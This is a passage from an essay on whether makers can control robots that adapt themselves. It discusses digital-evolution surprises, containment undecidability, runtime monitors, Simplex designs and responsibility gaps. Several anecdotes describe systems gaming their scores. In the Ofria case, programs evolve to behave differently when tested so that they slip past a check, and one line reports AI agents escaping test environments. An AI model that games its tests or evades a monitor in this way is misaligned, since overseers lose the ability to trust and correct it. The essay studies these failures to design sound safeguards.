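Wiener used a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM as an example of a machine escaping its maker's control. Four months later, Samuel published a refutation in *Science*. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he said that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. For example, a checkers program might derive the aim of guarding its back row from the aim of winning.

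Samuel meant this argument to cover self-modification too. He accepted that programs might change their own rules, and even that one machine might design a more capable one, but he insisted that no machine could do either until somebody had told it how.

Samuel held this view for decades. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified, and that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. He endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of the machine are only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. That is less reassuring than Samuel seems to have thought, because a stupid instruction can do great harm when a powerful machine carries it out.

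The claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in has two meanings. The first is that everything a machine does follows from its program and its inputs. This is true of Samuel's checkers program and of the hospital robot, and it rules out a machine that acquires a will by magic. The second is that the makers knew or intended everything the machine would do. Samuel's program is evidence against this, because it learned to beat him, and he had put in the winning moves only in the sense that he wrote the rules that led to them.

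Robots also receive a lot of input that doesn't come from their makers. In the corridor, this includes the lip of the lift, the wet floor and the patient with the walking frame. Two robots that leave the factory with identical software may drive differently after a year in different hospitals. Samuel's exception for malfunctions also matters more here, because robots often have to adapt to damage. After the wheel bends, the robot's software still follows its rules exactly, but it may produce movements that nobody has tested.

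Samuel therefore has a good answer to anyone who fears that a machine will develop a will of its own, and he gives a reason to keep looking for a responsible human when something goes wrong. But his argument doesn't show that makers can foresee what a robot will do or stop it, because a machine without a will can still be out of control, like a car with a jammed accelerator.

### What researchers scored and what they got

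*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who were surprised while evolving programs, simulated creatures and robots. In many of the accounts, the researchers had written every rule and still didn't expect the result.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping the creatures would evolve limbs or crawl like snakes. Instead, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that briefly gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he began scoring it.

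Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were just tall and never moved. He then changed the score to the distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. By this measure, some very tall creatures appeared to have improved their jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air without jumping.

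Another group used an evolutionary program to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. The program found a way to strike the box that forced the fingers apart, so that they held it firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

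Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici worked with physical robots that each had two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. Evolution set the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels, and the robots had to find a light. The researchers wondered whether evolution would rediscover a well-known design that steers smoothly towards the light. Some robots reversed into the light while facing the dark, and others reached it by spinning in uneven circles. Spinning was better than the well-known design in that it still worked at high motor speeds, coped better with small differences between the robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

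The six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues built gave its makers a similar surprise before it was damaged. Their program allowed five values for the share of time each foot spent on the ground, which made 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. One type required that none of the six feet ever touch the ground, and the team assumed that no such gait was possible. But the program found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

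The elbow walk was surprising, but it was one entry in a list whose categories the researchers had chosen. They could find it by looking through the list and delete it if they didn't want a robot to use it. It did no harm because it appeared in the laboratory, but a robot that learns in use may behave unexpectedly in a place where it could hurt someone, such as a hospital corridor.

None of these researchers could fully predict what their systems would do, but all of them could still intervene. Sims and Krcah could stop the program, look at what it had produced, change the scoring and start again. This supports the view that unforeseen behaviour is compatible with control, although starting again is much easier in a simulation than in a hospital. Krcah's case also shows that the power to intervene is of no use if nobody notices a problem. He had to watch the creatures to discover that their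 excellent scores were meaningless, and someone who had read only the scores would have had no reason to stop the program.

The collection can't show how common such surprises are. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of them, so the collection doesn't count experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Many surprises may also go unreported, because researchers usually publish the final experiment and leave out the failures that led to it. According to the paper, researchers get better with experience at predicting what evolution will produce, but it still sometimes surprises them.

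These cases are old, and most happened in simulation. In a more recent example of a misleading score, an arm that Chen and Tan simulated in 2026 missed targets that its software calculated it had reached. But they designed the test to expose this problem, so it gives little evidence of how often robots at work surprise their makers.

### No general test for harm

There is a limit to how far makers can avoid surprises by checking a robot's software before they let it run. In 1936, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

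If somebody wrote a procedure to predict whether any given program will eventually stop, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The program would run for ever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run for ever. The procedure would be wrong about this program, and since a programmer could do the same with any other procedure, none can be right about all programs.

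Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this result to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They suppose that a perfect harm checker exists and describe a program that runs any other program, then does something harmful as soon as that program stops. The combined program causes harm only if the other one stops, so a checker that could always predict the harm could also always predict the stopping, which is impossible.

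For example, the hospital robot might run a program that tests every even number from 4 upwards, and drives the robot into a wall at full speed if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. To certify that the robot would never hit the wall, someone would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproved since 1742.

Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, extends the limit to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written, such as its number of lines, which can simply be counted. But no general method can determine whether two programs always behave alike. If a robot rewrites its own software, its makers therefore have no method that always works for checking whether the new version behaves like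 the old one.

It can be hard to tell whether even a very small program will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a theoretical machine with only five working states that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop. When they wrote, researchers had been unable to analyse about 40 other machines of that size, so nobody knew whether any of them could run longer and still stop. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved in 2024 that none could. People can sometimes settle a hard question about particular programs even though no method will settle it for all programs.

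### Checking only what one builds

The main reply to the containment result depends on that distinction. Makers only have to check the robots they choose to build, and they can choose robots that are easy to check, so they don't need a checker that works on every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove useful things about restricted kinds of program, and give train scheduling as an example. They argue that this won't help with a superintelligence, which they define as a machine that can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Even if they are right, a robot that carries linen doesn't need to be able to run every possible program.

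The result also concerns a perfect checker, one that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that blocks anything it can't show to be safe. A hospital could accept such a checker, though it would stop some harmless changes and the antibiotic would sometimes be late. The simplest version blocks everything, which is safe but useless, so engineers would have to find out how much useful adaptation a cautious checker could allow.

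The proof also depends on programs that may run for ever, whereas the hospital robot has to stop and recharge. Its makers could in principle find out what it could do in one shift by simulating every possible shift, but there are far too many. A camera with only 100 pixels, each either black or white, can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, which is more than a million million million million million, and the robot would take many pictures a second. For most robots, this practical obstacle is more serious than the theoretical one.

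The reply gets weaker as a robot gains more freedom to change itself. Makers choose the software a robot ships with, but a self-adapting robot may later replace it. If the robot can only pick from stored gaits, the makers can test each gait before they sell the robot. If it can adjust the numbers in a neural network, there are too many possible controllers to test, so the makers have to check something that stays the same, such as a limit on speed. A robot that could write and run any code would be close to the general case the theorem covers.

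Testing doesn't remove surprises from learned controllers either. Vallor and Bekey describe unforeseen outputs from well-trained networks as rare but "virtually ineradicable". Their example is IBM's Watson, a computer that won the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Wheeler describes a network that had learned to recognise pictures of cars but no longer did so after researchers changed a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Makers can add such pictures to the training set, but Wheeler suspects that the problem would reappear elsewhere.

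The answer "Toronto" harmed nobody because the computer could only lose a point in a game. If a delivery robot fails to recognise a wheelchair, the result depends on the robot's speed and weight and on whether something else will stop it. Makers can often know those things in advance, even when they can't predict which picture will cause the mistake.

### A ball in a bowl

A ball released just inside the rim of a bowl with a few pebbles glued to the bottom will follow a path that is very hard to predict. But anyone can predict, without knowing the path, that the ball will stay in the bowl, because without a push it can't rise above the height at which it started.

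Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that someone can control a person or thing without controlling every force that acts on it. A skilled footballer can't control the wind but can allow for it, and sometimes use it to score.

The hospital robot's makers could limit how hard it can hit a patient by limiting its speed. If the robot weighs 60 kilograms and never moves faster than half a metre per second, it will hit a patient with at most ½ × 60 × 0.5² = 7.5 joules of energy, roughly that of a one-kilogram bag of sugar falling off a table. At 1.5 metres per second, it would be 67.5 joules, nine times as much. As long as the speed limit holds, the maximum applies to any way of driving that the robot discovers, including ones its makers never imagined. The makers can therefore decide before the robot leaves the factory whether 7.5 joules is still too much for a frail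 patient.

A predictable machine can still be unsafe. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Wheeler explains that the software detected the need for emergency braking about a second before the impact, but no automatic emergency brake was available. The engineers had left it out because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave in unexpected and dangerous ways. That concern was reasonable, but making the car more predictable also removed a limit on the harm it could do. The case did not involve self-adaptation, since the car was working as designed.

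The comparison with a ball is imperfect because a learning program may well find any gap in the limits that raises its score, whereas a ball doesn't search the rim for a low place.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which Charles Ofria worked with computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested the new version separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He switched to random inputs like those outside the test. The programs then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards.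 He finally succeeded by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves from one generation to the next and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

Ofria's first two limits failed because they applied to behaviour in a test, and he cared about behaviour outside it. The researchers with the robot arm made a similar mistake. They had stopped the gripper from opening and closing by itself, but the box could still force it open. In 2026, AI companies reported that agents had got out of their test environments, though these agents were software, not robots.

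Physical limits are harder to get around. Some of Sims's simulated swimmers twitched small body parts to exploit an error in the simulator, which gave them energy from nowhere. A real robot can't do that, and a motor too weak to break a patient's arm will stay too weak whatever the software learns. But a physical limit prevents only some kinds of harm, and a slow, weak robot can still block a fire door.

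Step 4 of the argument against releasing self-adapting robots is that makers can't fully control what they can't foresee. This is true if "fully" means in every detail, but it is also true of buses, dogs and footballs, and it isn't a good reason to keep a robot off the market. If full control means keeping the robot from doing serious harm, step 4 is false as it stands. Makers can prevent such harm without knowing what the robot will do, as long as they know what it can't do and those limits rule out serious harm.

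The makers still need some foresight to choose the limits. Somebody has to think of the fire door, or at least restrict where the robot may stop. The limits also have to stay in place while everything else changes. If the hospital robot can rewrite the part of its software that limits its speed, its makers can no longer rely on the figure of 7.5 joules.

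## Can limits hold while behaviour changes?

To stop a robot from learning to exceed a speed limit, engineers usually split the software into a controller that can change and a fixed component called a runtime monitor. The monitor is simpler than the controller. It checks each proposed action or change and blocks unsafe ones.

The monitor has to be simple enough to check. Makers can test a program that only compares a distance with a limit, and sometimes prove that it works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority. The controller may drive only while the assumptions that make it safe still hold, so nobody has to verify all of it.

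### A check between planning and acting

In the MAPE-K loop, the robot plans a change, then carries it out. MAPLE-K adds a step called Legitimate between the two. In *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, Baxter, van Acker and colleagues set out how the parts fit together. The Legitimate component checks whether the plan is safe, using the robot's recorded data and its analysis of the fault. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the planner has to produce another, or the robot uses a default plan that its makers already consider safe.

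Baxter and colleagues let the planner be a neural network and let a further loop adapt it, but they allow neither for the Legitimate step, which does the checking. Neural networks don't always comply with safety requirements, and a check that the robot could adapt would no longer be a fixed limit. The design also allows an extra checker between the loop and the robot, which examines the instructions again before the robot acts on them.

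The researchers tried the design on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a laser scanner. Debris stuck to the scanner can hide part of the robot's surroundings. The software used recent scans to estimate which directions were blocked, then worked out the shortest series of turns that would bring those directions into view. After simulations, they tested the physical robot with real obstructions. It often navigated well with much of its view blocked, although more slowly.

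The real robot also had problems that the simulation hadn't shown. Noise in the scanner's readings looked like brief obstructions, so the robot sometimes spun round for no reason. The scanner's software also made it hard to tell a blocked direction from one with nothing in range. Baxter and colleagues give no success rates, so the trial shows that the design can run on a real robot but not how reliable it is. A safety check can stop a change from hurting someone, but it doesn't ensure that the change is a good one, because it would allow a needless spin as long as the spin was safe.

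In this set-up, the loop runs on a separate, more powerful computer connected to the robot by a wireless network. A hospital robot set up this way might lose contact with its checker whenever it entered a lift. That would be tolerable if the robot kept its present behaviour until the connection came back, but dangerous if it changed its behaviour without approval.

MAPLE-K comes from RoboSAPIENS, a young European research project. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the project as in its early phase. By May 2026, the project's researchers had access to four real robots, including one for work in a coordinated fleet, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026).

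The check also depends on the tests behind it. *UAMTERS* (2026) points out that research on testing self-adapting robots has focused mostly on generating tests and less on whether the tests are any good. It proposes planting faults in the software and seeing how many the tests catch. If the hospital robot's makers planted 50 faults and the tests caught 45, the five missed faults would show them where to improve the tests. They still wouldn't know whether the tests would catch kinds of fault that nobody had thought of planting. A related problem, which Sartaj and colleagues list as unsolved, is how to keep verification efficient and thorough when the robot, and even its requirements, may change during use.

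### A simple controller in reserve

A plan that passes every check may still go wrong when the robot carries it out. The Simplex design deals with this by monitoring the robot as it moves. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a safe way to test complex new controllers and to update the software of machines that were already running. A robot that learns in use poses a similar problem, since each change it makes to its own behaviour is an untested update.

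Simplex has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that the makers do trust, and a monitor that selects which one drives the robot. The simple controller needs room to recover, so the makers work out in advance the conditions from which it can certainly bring the robot back to safety. Engineers call this set of conditions the region of attraction, and the monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the robot leaves it.

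Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, use a version in which the high-performance controller keeps learning on the real robot. Their monitor combines the robot's errors into a single number that reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region, and it switches controllers at some lower value. For the hospital robot, with invented figures, the number might be:

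score = (sideways drift ÷ 0.5 m)² + (heading error ÷ 30°)²

Suppose the monitor switches controllers at a score of 0.6. If the robot has drifted 0.2 metres and points 10 degrees off course, the score is 0.16 + 0.11 = 0.27, and the learned controller keeps driving. At 0.3 metres and 15 degrees, the score is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so the simple controller takes over, although neither error alone would have caused the switch.

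Cao and colleagues call the learning controller the student and the trusted one the teacher. When the teacher takes over, it controls the robot for a set time and brings it well back inside the safe region, so that the student has room for further mistakes. The teacher's actions also replace the student's unsafe ones in the memory that the student learns from. Both controllers run all the time, because the robot could lose control while the teacher started up.

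The researchers tested this method on a cart that balances a pole and on a real four-legged robot. They say it keeps the machine safe at every stage of learning, even if the student never learns to control it well. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) uses the same pairing for a four-legged robot that learns while it walks to a destination.

If the claim is right, makers need to predict what the teacher will do but not what the student will learn. The teacher relies on a physical model of the robot. Cao and colleagues include a term for the model's error in their equations and describe its size as unknown. If the error is large enough, no teacher can guarantee recovery. Their hope that such robots will learn to tolerate "unknown unknowns" is therefore more plausible for the student, which can learn from a surprise, than for the teacher, which has to cope with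 it immediately.

The decision to switch can be fast. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on a path-following wheeled robot whose high-performance controller had learned by imitating examples. They report that the design kept the robot safe when they introduced faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second would move about six millimetres in that longer time.

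But a quick switch is little use if the same fault affects both controllers. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that makers who rely on Simplex have to examine everything the controllers share, including sensors, power, processors and memory. They also have to show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the simple controller can keep the robot safe. The hospital robot's two controllers would share its wheels. If the simple controller can only brake in a straight line, a bent wheel may prevent that too. Stopping may also be unsafe in some places, such as in front of a fire door.

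### Correcting one command at a time

Shielding lets the learned policy keep controlling the robot but changes any unsafe command before it reaches the motors. In one common form, called a safety filter, the software looks for the smallest change that would make the command safe. If the hospital robot's policy commanded a fast left turn beside a wall, the filter might keep the turn but halve the speed. Simplex would instead switch full control to the simple controller for a while.

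Jäger and colleagues describe several problems with this filter, although it sounds like the least intrusive kind of guard. It has to solve a mathematical problem many times a second, and on some robots it may not finish in time. Sometimes the problem has no solution because the limits conflict, as when a robot has a patient in front of it, a bed behind it and a rule against stopping where it is. Near the edge of the safe region, the filter may also switch on and off rapidly, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors.

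Blending is smoother. The software averages the learned command and the trusted one, giving the trusted one more weight as danger increases. But the average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the learned controller steers left around a patient and the trusted controller steers right, the robot may drive straight at the patient.

A filter that always corrects the robot's mistakes can also affect what the robot learns. If the makers reward fast deliveries and the filter brakes before every collision, the robot may learn to drive at the limit all the time and rely on the filter to brake. It would then avoid collisions only as long as the filter worked. Makers can reduce this problem by counting each correction against the robot's score, or by teaching it the correct action, as Cao and colleagues do.

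They also have to keep checking the guard for gaps, because a robot that learns for years in one hospital could find them, much as evolving robots can over many generations.

### The hospital robot's brakes

At half a metre per second, the hospital robot would do little damage in a collision, but many deliveries would take too long. Suppose its makers let it go faster as long as it can always stop within the distance its sensor covers. The stopping distance is:

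d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the time it takes to react, and *a* is how hard it can brake. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes start to work, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The makers measure a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², and the sensor detects obstacles up to 1.5 metres away. The monitor calculates *d* for each speed the controller requests, and blocks the speed if *d* is more than 1.5 metres.

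| Situation | Speed | Distance the monitor calculates | True distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 1.5 m/s | 0.86 m | 0.86 m | Allowed |
| The robot learns to drive faster | 2.5 m/s | 2.06 m | 2.06 m | Blocked |
| A bent wheel cuts braking to 0.8 m/s² | 1.5 m/s | 0.86 m | 1.71 m | Allowed by mistake |

In the second case, the guard works as its makers intended. It doesn't need information about how the robot learned to drive at 2.5 metres per second or why that speed scored well. It would block any speed above about 2.08 metres per second, including speeds proposed by methods invented after its makers wrote it.

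The third case is the dangerous one because the formula is correct and the monitor performs every check, but the limit still fails because the monitor uses the braking figure for a wheel in good condition. If a patient is standing 1.5 metres away when the sensor detects her, the robot will still be moving at about 0.57 metres per second when it reaches her. The 60-kilogram robot would hit her with about 10 joules of energy, more than the 7.5 joules allowed by the limit of half a metre per second.

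Because robots often adapt to damage, the guard is most likely to be wrong when the controller is changing most. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* recommends testing vehicles under conditions such as tyres new to the software, different grip under different wheels, and grip that changes gradually. A gradual loss of braking may be harder to notice than a bent wheel, since no single journey looks unusual.

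The robot could measure its own braking each time it stopped. If it stops from one metre per second in 25 centimetres, its deceleration is 2 m/s². If it needs 63 centimetres, its deceleration is about 0.8 m/s², and the monitor should limit the robot to just under 1.4 metres per second. But a monitor that updates its figures is no longer completely fixed, and a faulty measurement could make it let the robot go too fast.

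One solution would be to keep the formula fixed and let the braking figure change by itself only in the cautious direction. The robot could lower the figure immediately after a bad stop, but a technician would have to approve any increase. A measurement error might then make the robot needlessly slow but couldn't make it faster. Requiring approval only for increases would also cause the least disruption, because the robot could keep working while it waited.

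It would not protect against errors in figures that nobody thought to update. Suppose a smear on the sensor cuts its range from 1.5 metres to 0.8. The brakes can still stop the robot in 0.86 metres from 1.5 metres per second, but it no longer detects a patient in time. The makers would have to monitor the sensor too, and the TurtleBot trial shows how hard it can be to tell a blocked scanner from an empty room.

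Driving slowly makes all of these errors less dangerous. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a mistake about the brakes adds much less distance at low speed. At 0.3 metres per second, even a robot braking at only 0.1 m/s² would stop in 0.51 metres. The robot with the bent wheel could therefore try out new ways of driving at that speed before anyone knew how badly its brakes were affected. Once the robot had measured its braking, the monitor could let it speed up.

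### Values that change inside fixed limits

A robot can't use a stopping-distance rule to decide whether saving a minute is worth waking the patients on a ward. Some researchers therefore want robots to follow ethical rules as well as physical ones. Ethical rules raise the same problem of what should stay fixed and what the robot may change.

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) object that most systems have their ethics built in before anyone uses them, even though people disagree about what is right and their views change with the situation. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Hard ethics consists of the limits that law, regulation and safety impose, while soft ethics deals with choosing among the acceptable options that remain. They would keep the hard limits fixed and let the system revise its soft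 preferences during use, partly by negotiating between the people it affects.

One example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must always obey aviation rules, but it may have to weigh collecting good data against disturbing wildlife or intruding on the privacy of people nearby. The right balance could depend on the season or on what the local community thinks. The designers would specify how the drone collects people's preferences, updates them and detects conflicts, rather than setting the balance themselves.

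In the hospital, the fixed part would include the stopping-distance rule, a ban on blocking fire doors, and any legal limits on the robot's task and movements. A patient who sleeps badly might ask the robot to avoid her corridor after midnight, while the night nurse wants medicines to arrive quickly. The robot could adapt by using that corridor after midnight only for urgent medicines. Neither the makers nor lawmakers needed to foresee this arrangement, and it can't make the robot unsafe as long as the fixed part works.

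The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that such negotiation works on a robot. Somebody would have to decide whose preferences count, including whether to count those of an unconscious patient or a visitor who never meets the robot. Somebody would also have to sort the rules into fixed and revisable ones, and some rules belong partly in both groups. Privacy law, for example, may forbid the robot to keep pictures of patients but put few limits on how long it may linger outside an open door. People have to do this sorting, because a robot that did it could move a rule out of the fixed group.

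Sartaj and colleagues describe SLEEC, a language for writing social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that can include exceptions and time limits. A hospital might require a robot to give way to a patient within two seconds unless the robot is carrying an emergency medicine. Sartaj and colleagues consider it a key challenge to ensure that a robot keeps following such rules as its surroundings change.

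In *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics* (2018), the robotics researcher Alexandre Pitti wants robots to learn ethics as children do, by imitating people, acting and making mistakes, instead of being given written rules. He argues that a robot experiences every situation through its body and senses, and that an abstract rule in a separate module won't connect with them properly. He thinks ethics should develop together with the rest of the robot's behaviour.

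This might produce a robot that handles unfamiliar situations more sensibly than one with a list of rules. But Pitti reports no experiment to support his argument, and he admits that the robot would have to act and perhaps fail while it learned. A 60-kilogram robot learning not to hit people could hit them much harder than a toddler can. Pitti also expects robots to pick up people's biases along with their social rules. If the night staff wedge a fire door open with a linen cage, the robot may learn that this is acceptable.

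His approach also makes the robot's ethics hard to protect, because if its values are spread throughout its controller, the makers can't keep them fixed while the controller changes. They could still impose a separate speed limit on the robot, much as parents put a guard around a fire before a child understands why fire is dangerous. The guard doesn't interfere with the child's moral education, and the parents can remove it when she is older.

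Even a separate set of ethical rules may be easy to change. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, found it "remarkably easy" to turn a robot that helped a person into one that competed with her or misled her. They had to change only one line of code. To help people, a robot needs to understand what they want, and it can use that understanding against them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent such misuse, and that robots need governance backed by law.

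Their finding concerns people who alter a robot on purpose. A self-adapting robot might make a similar change by accident if it could alter the part of its software that judges outcomes, though their experiments didn't test this. Dusparic and Cardozo think researchers should work out how to build ethical principles into robots that can modify their own goals before giving those robots full control over their behaviour.

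If the hospital robot's values were reversed, its physical limits would still hold, but even a slow robot could give a confused patient the wrong directions. Limits on movement therefore can't replace limits on values, although they let makers prevent collisions without relying on the robot's values.

### What limits cost

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity in programs that keep producing new things instead of solving one set problem. People run such programs to get results that nobody would have thought of, but tight limits may rule out the best of those results along with the dangerous ones. The three researchers considered it an open question whether people can direct this creativity without losing it.

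Limits can rule out useful behaviour, but how much this matters depends on the robot's job. A rule that a six-legged robot must always keep a foot on the ground would have prevented Cully and colleagues' program from finding that the robot could walk on its elbows. A hospital would lose nothing by such a rule, but a robot that had lost the use of its feet in a collapsed mine might need that gait. Limits can also lead to new behaviour. The robot arm with the disabled gripper developed a new way of holding the box because the obvious one was no longer available.

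A cautious limit has little effect on a robot that rarely needs to work near its limits. If the hospital robot's makers had assumed the worst from the start and set the monitor for braking of 0.8 m/s², even when the wheels were sound, the robot's top speed would be just under 1.4 metres per second. If it normally drove at 1.5, a 200-metre delivery would take about ten seconds longer, and a wheel bent in this way would no longer cause the monitor to overestimate the robot's braking. If the hospital needed it to drive at 2.08 metres per second, each delivery would take almost half as long again.

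Better guards can also restrict the learned controller less. In a Simplex design, the makers have to estimate the region from which the simple controller can recover. If they overestimate it, the robot may get into a situation it can't recover from, and if they underestimate it, the monitor interrupts the learned controller unnecessarily. Older methods often use one cautious estimate for all conditions. Jäger and colleagues do the difficult calculations in advance for many separate conditions, and the robot then combines the results for its current situation. They also give the robot several trusted controllers, because one may be able to recover where another can't. This lets the learned controller keep driving in more situations without weakening the guarantee.

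This works because the makers have equations for how a wheeled robot moves along a path. They would have much more trouble with a robot that changes its own body or invents new kinds of task, since they can't prepare equations for a body that doesn't exist yet. A monitor that allows only changes it can show are safe would tend to block the most original ones first, even if they were harmless.

Makers can recover some of the useful changes that limits block by testing them later. If the hospital robot finds a promising new movement at three in the morning and the monitor blocks it, the technician can test it in an empty bay at seven and add it to the permitted range. The four-hour delay matters little if one robot only occasionally finds a new movement. A robot built for open-ended learning might produce thousands of new movements in a night, and the technician would have time to test only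 a few.

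## Who answers for what the robot has taught itself?

Suppose all the hospital robot's safeguards work and it still hurts somebody. Over several months of night deliveries, it has learned to save time on left turns by swinging its back end wide. One night its rear corner catches a patient's walking frame at half a metre per second, well inside the speed limit, and she falls and breaks her hip. The engineers who built the robot have never seen it turn like that. The night nurse is at the other end of the ward, and the manager who accepted responsibility for it in writing is asleep at home.

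In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that for some harms of this kind it would be unjust to blame anybody. He began with the ordinary division of responsibility, in which a machine's manual describes what it does in normal use. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer answers for anything else the machine does. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who sets fire to his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. No manual could have described the wide left turn, because the robot hadn't learned it when the firm wrote the manual.

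In outline, Matthias argued:

1. People can justly blame someone for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use acts partly on experience that its makers didn't supply and can't fully check.
3. Its operators can't predict this behaviour either, and often can't supervise the machine closely enough to correct it.
4. So for some of the harm it does, neither the makers nor the operators had the knowledge and control that blame requires.
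5. Society won't give up such machines, so it has to find another way of dealing with these cases.

Matthias supported the second step with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct each error. The maker of a neural network can't read what it has learned and has to test it from outside. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date, and the maker has to permit some errors because the machine learns from them. He imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. He also described a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift's makers might be able to prove that it would become efficient in the long run, but they couldn't use that proof to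 predict how it would perform on a particular morning.

Matthias didn't think statistics helped, and wrote in a footnote that knowing 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But people often blame each other on the basis of this kind of knowledge. A driver who speeds past a school every morning is to blame if he hits a child, even though he didn't know whether he would hit one, or which. Blame seems to require knowing only the kind of harm that might happen, and the makers of learning robots often know that. If the firm knew that robots rewarded for speed tend to cut corners, and it set no minimum distance from people, it deserves blame for the broken hip even though nobody there imagined the wide turn. The gap is then smaller than Matthias suggested, but it still contains harms of a kind that careful makers couldn't have expected, and harms they had good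 reason to risk.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that killing in war is permissible only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths. He thought nobody could when a weapon chooses its own targets, because the programmers may have warned the army that it was unpredictable, the commander doesn't control its choices, and punishing the machine would make no sense. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, whereas Matthias thought that people couldn't do without learning machines. Sparrow's requirement is harder to apply to a hospital robot, since people accept some risk from lifts and trolleys without first settling who would be to blame.

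### Tracking and tracing

Critics of autonomous weapons wanted armies to keep "meaningful human control" over them, and many policymakers agreed without a detailed account of what that involved. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, which they hoped to extend to other machines like self-driving cars. They adapted both from a theory of when people control their own actions. In that theory, a person lacks the control that makes her responsible if she can't act on good reasons she recognises, as may happen with a severe phobia, or if she acts on reasons that aren't her own, as after brainwashing.

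The first condition, tracking, is that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would change to match if either were different. A system can fail this condition while giving the right answers. Most of the wolf pictures used to train one program had snow in them, so it learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

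The hospital robot could make the same sort of mistake. Suppose it has learned to slow down when the corridor lights are bright, because patients are usually walking about then. It would slow down for patients during the day, but at three in the morning, with the lights dimmed, it would pass one at full speed. Its makers could discover this by testing it with people in a dark corridor. The hospital could also make tracking easier by giving the robot a service corridor that patients don't use, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars.

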